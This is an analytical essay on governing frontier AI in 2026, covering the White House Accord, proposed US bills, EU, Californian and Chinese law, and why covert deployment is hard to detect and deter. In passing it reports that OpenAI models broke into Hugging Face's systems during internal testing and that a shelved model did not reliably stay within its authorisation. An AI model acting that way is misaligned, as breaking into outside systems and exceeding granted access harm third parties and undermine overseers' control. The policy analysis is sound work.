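On 29 September, Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and give a board committee oversight of all this. Asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reproduced the Accord's full text, considers this the most important line because competitors would normally worry about antitrust suits if they discussed limits on their products, and the White House had in effect encouraged them to talk.

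A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, officials and signatories of the AI accord agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside assessors in November.

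The Accord covers more of what happens inside the developer than the June controls did. Its monitoring is supposed to prevent models from breaking into outside systems, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's while still in internal testing. However, the Accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and a company that ignored the Accord would face no legal penalty.

Several members of Congress want binding rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI firms, and override state AI laws. Three more detailed proposals were available by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place. Law firms and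 the trade press have described other proposals, including a draft from Anthropic (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026) and a ban on superintelligence (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

| Proposal | Main power | Reach over use inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before a model's release | The approval requirement applies to release |
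| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test models, and the commerce secretary can block release | Tests come before internal deployment as well |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Orders can suspend development or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Covers only systems offered to third parties |
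| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Covers a model's use as well as its release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | The pause applies before release |

The AI Kill Switch Act defines its scope in a way that leaves out the case that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and that the breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model that a company uses only internally earns nothing directly, so it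 may fall outside the bill even if it is dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating internal use directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its main weakness, they say, is that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders, would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the bill passed in January 2027, those measures would not take effect until July 2028.

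Anthropic's draft sets a much stricter standard for intervention. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model. Under this draft, the Commerce Department could not have repeated its order of 12 June without going to court, and the minor vulnerabilities that Anthropic described would hardly have persuaded a judge.

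Other proposals would regulate AI companies as well as individual models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and to get approval before releasing high-risk systems. The framework has not been introduced as a bill and does not yet define "AI company."

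Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump can veto bills and has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Of the three detailed proposals of early December, only the SAFE AI Act draft had sponsors from both parties.

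### Laws in Europe, the American states and China

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for large models on providers that put them on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission earlier, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The 100-day run on 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass this threshold after about 29 days.

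Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal and recall take a model off the market, but they do not by themselves stop its developer from running it.

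The Act's treatment of internal use is less clear. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, the duties also should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The imaginary company Halden could plausibly claim this exemption while using its model to plan a successor, but its claim would be weaker if it also used the model to write software it sold. Once a model is on the market, its provider must also consider risks that arise from development, so a company that sells a model in Europe has fewer grounds for ignoring the risks of using the same model internally.

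California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

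But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and developers don't have to publish their report on a new model until then. A company that keeps a model to itself must send the state a periodic summary, but it doesn't have to tell the public anything specific about that model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't allow it to forbid a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

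China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, control public release more tightly. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. For chatbots open to the public, this is in effect a condition of launch. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to that public. Halden could therefore run its model internally in China without any filing under these measures.

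The Chinese rules also serve a different purpose from the American controls. They require providers to keep generated content consistent with "core socialist values" and free of material that threatens the state, and they also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A model that only its developer uses to find weaknesses in encryption raises none of the content issues that the assessment was designed to check.

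### What companies have held back

Companies have sometimes restricted themselves more than any law required, usually through published capability thresholds. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos in April, for example, came two months before the executive order.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut back on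 safety.

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was to withhold a model from release. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to shelve the model, and the company gave up revenue by doing so. But a company's staff might still be allowed to use a model it doesn't sell, and the model could exceed its authority on the company's computers as well as on a customer's.

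### Do release controls widen the gap?

The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argued that the June measures slow model releases but not training. The gap between what the public can use and what the companies have internally would therefore "steadily widen".

The first half of this argument fits the texts, since the executive order, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement and the Chinese filing rules all apply when a developer plans to give a model to others. The second half needs a further assumption. thezvi agrees that development continues during a review, but expects the delay to leave the public a fixed amount behind.

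A simple calculation shows where they differ. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, and the public receives each model *L* months after its developer starts using it. The internal model can then handle tasks longer than the public one by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

With a doubling time of four months and a delay of two months, the gap is a factor of about 1.4, and it stays constant as long as both numbers do. It grows if reviews take longer or progress speeds up. With a doubling time of two months, for example, the same delay gives a factor of 2. So if the delay is fixed, the gap widens only if progress accelerates. Companies may speed up progress by using their unreleased models to build better ones. They would do this even without a review, but a review gives them more time with the best model before outsiders have it.

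Release controls could also slow or speed up development. Hyperdimensional argues that companies recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months when it is both new and widely available. If so, long delays would leave less money for the next model. But a company that cannot yet serve customers with its newest model may have spare chips for research, which could speed up development, the opposite of the pacing proposals' aim. Neither effect is likely to be large when a review lasts two weeks.

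The delays the government imposed in 2026 were short. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 stayed in restricted preview for about two weeks. The companies' own decisions created a larger gap. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its planned release altogether, and the models whose discoveries about encryption unsettled the markets in December had been in testing for an unknown part of the preceding months. The evidence so far supports Curran's point about which activity the controls affect, but not yet his forecast that they will steadily widen the gap.

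The controls affect what outsiders know about a model as well as whether they can use it, and the effect depends on who the outsiders are. A government that tests a model before release learns about it earlier than it otherwise would, while customers and independent researchers learn about it later. The benchmark that the executive order calls for is also classified. Hyperdimensional objects to this concentration of knowledge and access. It argues that if only a few companies and the federal government can use the best systems, those who already hold power will use them in ways the public cannot inspect. It adds that developers need large-scale use by real customers to find out which safeguards work.

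Supporters of release controls reply that critics are judging the controls by the wrong danger. A review before release is meant to keep a tool for cyber attacks away from criminals and hostile states while defenders get a head start, as about 100 infrastructure organisations did with Mythos 5. thezvi calls the June procedure opaque and politicised, but still prefers having some policy to the earlier one of imposing no restrictions and gathering no information. He also thinks the first few weeks of delay do little harm, because companies have other preparations to make in that time. He estimates that American models are about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month wait would still leave a lead of about seven months.

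This reply justifies a short review of models that could help an attacker. It also suggests closing the gap by adding duties on internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft would, while keeping the review. The reply is less convincing about what happens inside the developer, because a review that begins with a planned release happens only if the developer wants to release something. A company that earns more by using a model than by selling access to it has no reason to submit the model, and neither does a state laboratory that never intended to sell anything.

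## Why is covert deployment the central difficulty?

Lawmakers could extend release rules to internal use, and states could agree not to run certain systems at all. But either step would restrain only those who expected a breach to be discovered soon enough for them to face consequences.

### The incentive to cheat

In the earlier example, two rival states ban autonomous cyber attacks by AI. If one state secretly breaks the ban, it gains a larger advantage than it would have in an open race, because its rival has held back. The more confident a state is that its rival will comply, the more it can expect to gain by cheating.

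Let *G* be the gain from cheating if nobody finds out, *L* the loss if somebody does, and *p* the chance of detection, with compliance counting as zero. On average, cheating brings

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is negative, so a state guided by the average would comply, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain equals the loss, a detection chance *p* just above one half is enough to deter a violation. If the gain is nine times the loss, *p* must exceed 0.9. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) derives the same threshold for a state considering an attack on a military coalition, with *p* as the chance of retaliation, and calls the model deliberately simplified. In practice, deterrence depends on the would-be violator's own estimate of *p*, so monitoring that is better than the violator believes can catch a violation it failed to deter.

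The loss can include sanctions and the end of any benefits from the agreement. It can also include much tighter surveillance, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) mentions as a consequence for identified violators.

The formula also assumes that a violator forfeits the gain when caught. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard inspection game, in which a violator keeps the gain and pays a penalty. To deter a violation, the chance of detection must then exceed the gain divided by the penalty, which is impossible when the gain is larger than the penalty. For example, a developer that made $9 million from a hidden use and paid California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would be $8 million ahead, even if the state caught every case.

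Much therefore depends on whether detection comes early enough to stop the violator from keeping the gain.

### Detection in time

Timely detection requires that

time to detect + time to respond < time to decisive advantage or irreversible harm.

Suppose inspectors visit each data centre every 90 days and always recognise a forbidden system when they see one. If the forbidden use starts at a random point between visits, they find it after 45 days on average. If governments then need 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out, they stop the use an average of 105 days after it began. That is fast enough to stop a two-year weapons project, but far too slow if the system can disable a power grid within a week.

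*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time two countries would have if both paused frontier AI development and one secretly resumed. In its illustrative case, the lagging country is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That share disappears as the gap closes, so the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the same secret effort would take only 5.7 months.

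Under Gan's further assumptions about what each country gains from the agreement and what monitoring costs, cooperation is worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Several of the main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so the dates deserve little weight. The direction is more reliable, because a secret project with more chips will generally finish sooner.

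A shorter window also makes the deterrence condition harder to meet. If a monitor has a chance *q* of noticing a violation each month, its chance of noticing within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of noticing within a year, *q* must be about 17 per cent. If the window is six months, *q* must be about 32 per cent, and if it is one month, 90 per cent.

Gan's model concerns secret development, but covert deployment can leave less time, because an operator with a finished model has its full abilities from the first day. Identifying the operator also takes time. OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face intrusion took some days to come to light, even though the company was not trying to hide a treaty violation.

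### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. So 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and 1,000 draw about 1.3 megawatts.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends mainly on memory. A trillion weights take up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold them. Using 16 leaves some room for the data the model is processing.

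| H100s | Approximate power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kilowatts | Run one copy of a trillion-weight model |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Run about 60 copies |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Train with 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Train with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days |

Each copy can work on many requests at once, so 60 copies could run a large group of AI agents. The 3,000 chips hidden behind an aluminium smelter in the earlier example would draw about 4 MW, while a large smelter draws several hundred MW. Even an undeclared cluster within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could run one copy.

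Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe monitoring inference as critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitor has to know about all of it. A monitor enforcing a cap on training can miss a few isolated chips, because they contribute little to a large run, but one enforcing a ban on use has to find them, because they may be running the forbidden model. Each additional actor with a copy of the model also adds places to search.

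Training would be harder to detect under an agreement than it is today, which would narrow its contrast with deployment. Developers now train in a few large data centres because they have no reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect a state evading a ban on large training runs to spread the work over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6.5 MW. The state would still need to connect many such sites, whereas copies of a finished model can work independently.

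A serious counter-argument is that a deployment large enough to change the balance of power may need very many chips. A state that wanted AI to do the work of millions of people, or to run a national research programme, would need large data centres and the electricity to run them. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, a hidden project with a hundredth of a rival's chips and equally capable models would advance at a tenth of the rival's pace. It would soon fall behind a rival that was still racing, although it could gradually overtake one that had stopped.

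The counter-argument is convincing for economic and industrial uses, but much weaker where a single success is enough. Once a model has found a usable flaw in an encryption standard or designed a biological weapon, its operator can use the result without running the model again.

### The price of letting inspectors in

States could try to solve the problem by opening every data centre to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often refuse. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor still notices the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the cost of arming, the state complies only if

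[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*T*,

where *S* is the most that the other state can offer for compliance and *T* is the benefit of having the new weapon rather than being caught without it. Suppose *T* is five times *S*. If λ is 0.1, τ must be at least 0.44. If the state can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, τ must be 1, which means that monitoring has to be perfect.

The first λ appears in the formula because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, to gain bargaining power. A state that used AI to read its rival's encrypted messages would have good reason to keep that secret, so the monitor would need to be even better.

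Inspectors could in principle watch every possible site, but they would also see things that would help an enemy. A workable agreement must therefore give them enough access to detect cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access does both. Coe and Vaynman show that if watching every site revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

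In Iraq, for example, the government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct some inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The most contested sites included Saddam's palaces and the facilities of the office responsible for both protecting him and concealing weapons programmes. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

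Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which took years to build and were too large to hide, so espionage was enough to verify compliance. A similar conflict between the need to verify compliance and the fear of spying helped keep underground explosions out of the 1963 nuclear test ban.

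An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, applies this reasoning to AI. A monitor checking a training run might ask about a data centre's chips, connections, usage and network traffic. The answers could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites support military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. The essay proposes that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the equipment has collected. It concedes that whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture.

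### Where AI sits among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and at how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and wide use makes that access more dangerous to grant.

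| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Intercontinental missiles after 1970: treaties with few obstacles to detection | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: treaties that relied on national intelligence | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there, and it has serious verification problems. A technology can also move into the zone, as satellites did. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed.

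They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The War on the Rocks essay places frontier computing somewhere between the extremes, because a large training cluster is a visible industrial installation even though it serves many purposes. Both judgements are reasonable if they refer to different activities. Training at scale is fairly easy to recognise, but the purpose of a running model is not, because the same weights on the same chips can repair a company's software or search a rival's for weaknesses. Inspectors can't settle the matter by examining the model either, since its weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. On the second variable, AI already has many civilian uses and a growing number of military ones, so inspections could expose a great deal.

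A cruder rule can make violations easier to recognise. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have had to tell an army lorry from a delivery van, but the ban would have badly damaged the civilian economy. The MIRI draft's ban on large undeclared clusters works in a similar way and does much less harm, but it doesn't help inside a declared data centre, where permitted and forbidden uses can run side by side.

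Another approach Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone is to regulate their use but not their possession. States would watch for effects, such as a cyber attack, and would need less access to each other's secrets, but they could respond only after the damage. They might accept this for attacks on ordinary company networks, but the approach fails the timing condition if the first violation is irreversible.

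### How much does an alarm prove?

When permitted and forbidden uses look alike, monitors make more mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes between accusing someone who is complying, which is a false alarm, and failing to detect a violation. How often each error occurs affects how much an alarm should change a government's mind.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is running a forbidden system. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where there is a violation and in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve cheating and produce 40 alarms, while the other 950 would produce 47 or 48 false ones. After an alarm, the chance of cheating is therefore

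(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46.

After the alarm, the rival is nine times as likely to be cheating as it seemed before, but it is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Without an alarm, the chance of cheating falls to about 1 per cent.

A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance that a violation has occurred from 46 to 93 per cent. But if the government waits for both alarms, it will catch only 64 per cent of violations (0.8 × 0.8). Under the original deterrence condition, an 80 per cent chance of detection deters a state whose gain is less than four times its loss. At 64 per cent, the gain must be less than about 1.8 times the loss. Requiring both alarms therefore makes the government less likely to punish an innocent state, but it also makes cheating more attractive. If the same trick can fool both sensors, they are not independent,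 and the second would add much less.

### Would better detection be enough?

Treating covert deployment as the central difficulty means assuming that states want restraint, have defined it clearly and would act on a breach. Any of these assumptions could be false even if monitoring were perfect.

**Lack of common interest.** Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, since states can admit inspectors. The War on the Rocks essay adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept even perfect monitoring. In Gan's model, both countries may keep racing even when an agreement would leave each better off. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make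 agreements possible.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the main obstacle is political. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors in AI companies, with access to messages, code and records of computing use, and argues that they could verify a slowdown without new technology. In the online discussion, one reader objects that inspectors would still have no access to classified sites. Another replies that chip tracking could ensure that those sites had too few chips to matter. This reply is stronger for training than for inference, where even a few chips may matter.

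There can be no agreement without a common interest, so the lack of one is the first obstacle. But it is connected to verification, since an agreement's political prospects can depend on verification, as Harack and colleagues argue.

**Unclear thresholds.** Inspectors with complete access to Halden, the imaginary company that reported its working model as "under evaluation", might still disagree about whether it had deployed the model. Vague rules also produce more false alarms and give violators more excuses. Drafters can partly fix this by basing rules on things inspectors can count, such as chips, though the count becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. Even where a clear rule is possible, inspectors still have to find those who secretly break it.

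Weak enforcement makes covert deployment harder to deter. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless they expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the deterrence condition, *p* should therefore be the chance that others both detect a breach and respond to it. If they respond only half the time, even perfect detection gives a *p* of 0.5, which is too low to deter a violator whose gain exceeds the loss.

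Better monitoring cannot make up for this. Between two leading AI powers, however, enforcement may be easier than in most treaties, because the side harmed by a violation can resume its own development without anyone's permission. Gan expects a government to do so when regaining its position is worth the extra cost and risk. That threat does little to deter a small group using stolen weights, because the group was never competing to develop AI.

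Covert deployment is the central difficulty for states that want mutual restraint and would respond to a breach, when the forbidden system can run on a small number of chips and cause lasting harm within weeks. For a national law that covers a few known companies, weak penalties and loose definitions are probably bigger problems than concealment, because the regulator knows where to look and the law can give it powers to demand records.

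## How many actors could deploy a powerful system, and why does the number matter?

A regulator's task is manageable if only a few known companies can run powerful AI systems. Each additional actor that can run them is one more to watch and one more that might deploy a system when it should not.

### The most optimistic judgement decides

In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem that arises when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each relies on its own judgement. If the step is harmful,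 most of them will probably see that, but the step will be taken if even one of them judges it favourably, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor.

In the paper's model, each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Let *p* be the chance that an actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If *n* actors err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

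1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 2 per cent chance of erring (*p* = 0.02), the chance that at least one errs is about 10 per cent with five actors and 64 per cent with 50. To bring the risk with 50 actors down to 10 per cent, each would have to err about once in 500 decisions instead of once in 50.

A harmful deployment can happen even if no actor is selfish or biased. Actors may overestimate a system's value as often as they underestimate it, but only the overestimates lead to deployment, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of actors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 50 by about 2.2. Actors who agree on the facts but want different things can produce a similar result, which economists writing about geoengineering call the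 "free-driver" problem.

The curse also applies in reverse when any one actor can block a step, as the United States and China can by veto in the MIRI draft.

### Shared errors and possible remedies

Independence is a strong assumption for AI developers, who read the same research, use similar tests and hire each other's staff. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, a flawed but widely trusted safety test misleads every actor, and that otherwise each errs independently 1 per cent of the time. Each actor's overall chance of error is still about 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 50 goes ahead falls from 64 per cent under full independence to 40 per cent. If all errors were shared, that chance would be 2 per cent for any number of actors. The drawback is that no actor would object to a shared error, because all of them would make it.

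Actors also differ in how likely they are to deploy a powerful system, so the number of capable actors is a poor measure of danger without some idea of who they are. If 49 cautious actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of deploying one and a single reckless actor has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one deploys is about 33 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the reckless actor.

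Bostrom and colleagues advise well-meaning actors to be less willing to act alone when others could act too. They can start by pooling their evidence. If that isn't possible, an actor can ask what it would believe if it knew that everyone else had decided against the step, much as a careful bidder at an auction remembers that the winner has often overestimated the prize. In one example, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the step's value is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above one. An actor can also keep its own opinion but defer to a law or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

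Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. The historical record supports tolerating dissidents who publish embarrassing documents, but it is a weaker guide to irreversible steps, because one large enough disaster would outweigh a long run of successes.

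### What the number does to a monitor

These remedies depend on actors who are willing to hold back. A covert deployer has already decided not to, so someone has to find it. Suppose that each actor has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a ban in a given year, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of violations in time. The chance that at least one violation gets through is then

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)ⁿ,

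or 1 per cent with five actors, 10 per cent with 50 and 63 per cent with 500. A monitor this good makes 50 actors about as risky as five unmonitored ones.

False alarms also increase with the number of actors. In the earlier example, monitoring raised an alarm in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and 5 per cent of cases without one. If a monitor with those error rates checked 50 actors, one of whom was cheating, it would raise an average of 0.8 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones. With 500 actors and ten cheats, about 25 innocent parties would have to be investigated and two cheats would be missed, which is too many if a single use can do lasting damage.

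### Who can train a frontier system?

Few organisations can train a model at the frontier. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 at $3 billion to $5 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has estimated how much computing power the leading American developers use for research, training and inference together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

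| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even the smallest of them could fill six clusters of 100,000 chips.

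Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, but several are close behind them in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At least six developers had reached that score by the end of May 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Z.ai, another Chinese company, was less than a tenth of a point short, and SpaceXAI and DeepSeek were a few points lower. In total, about nine organisations could train a model at or near the frontier.

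Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the world total to Google and just over 5 per cent to all Chinese companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a monitor could cover much of the world's AI computing through the records of a few cloud companies. The shares differ somewhat by location. According to Epoch AI, the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China contained 15 per cent.

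But even a small share of the world's AI chips is a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. China's 5 per cent is therefore about a million, or ten clusters of 100,000, not counting smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Owners outside the five largest, including China, hold nearly six million in total. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI could not attribute a significant minority of all chips to any major company or to China, and the owners of those chips would presumably be the hardest for a monitor to list.

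### Who can run one?

Far more organisations can run a finished model than can train one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that, with 2.8 trillion weights, it is by far the largest open-weight model. By the earlier memory calculation, about 40 H100s could run it. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 40 would cost about $1.25 million, less than a two-thousandth of the price of the large training cluster. An operator could also rent them by the hour.

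Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. The last two rows of the table below are rough inferences from these costs, because nobody has counted the actors who could run such models.

| Ability | What it takes | Who had it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at or near the frontier | 10,000 to 100,000 chips and an expert staff | About nine developers |
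| Run a closed frontier model | The weights and a few dozen chips | The developer, its cloud providers and anyone who has stolen the weights |
| Run the largest open-weight model | About 40 chips, bought or rented | Thousands of companies, universities, agencies and criminal groups |
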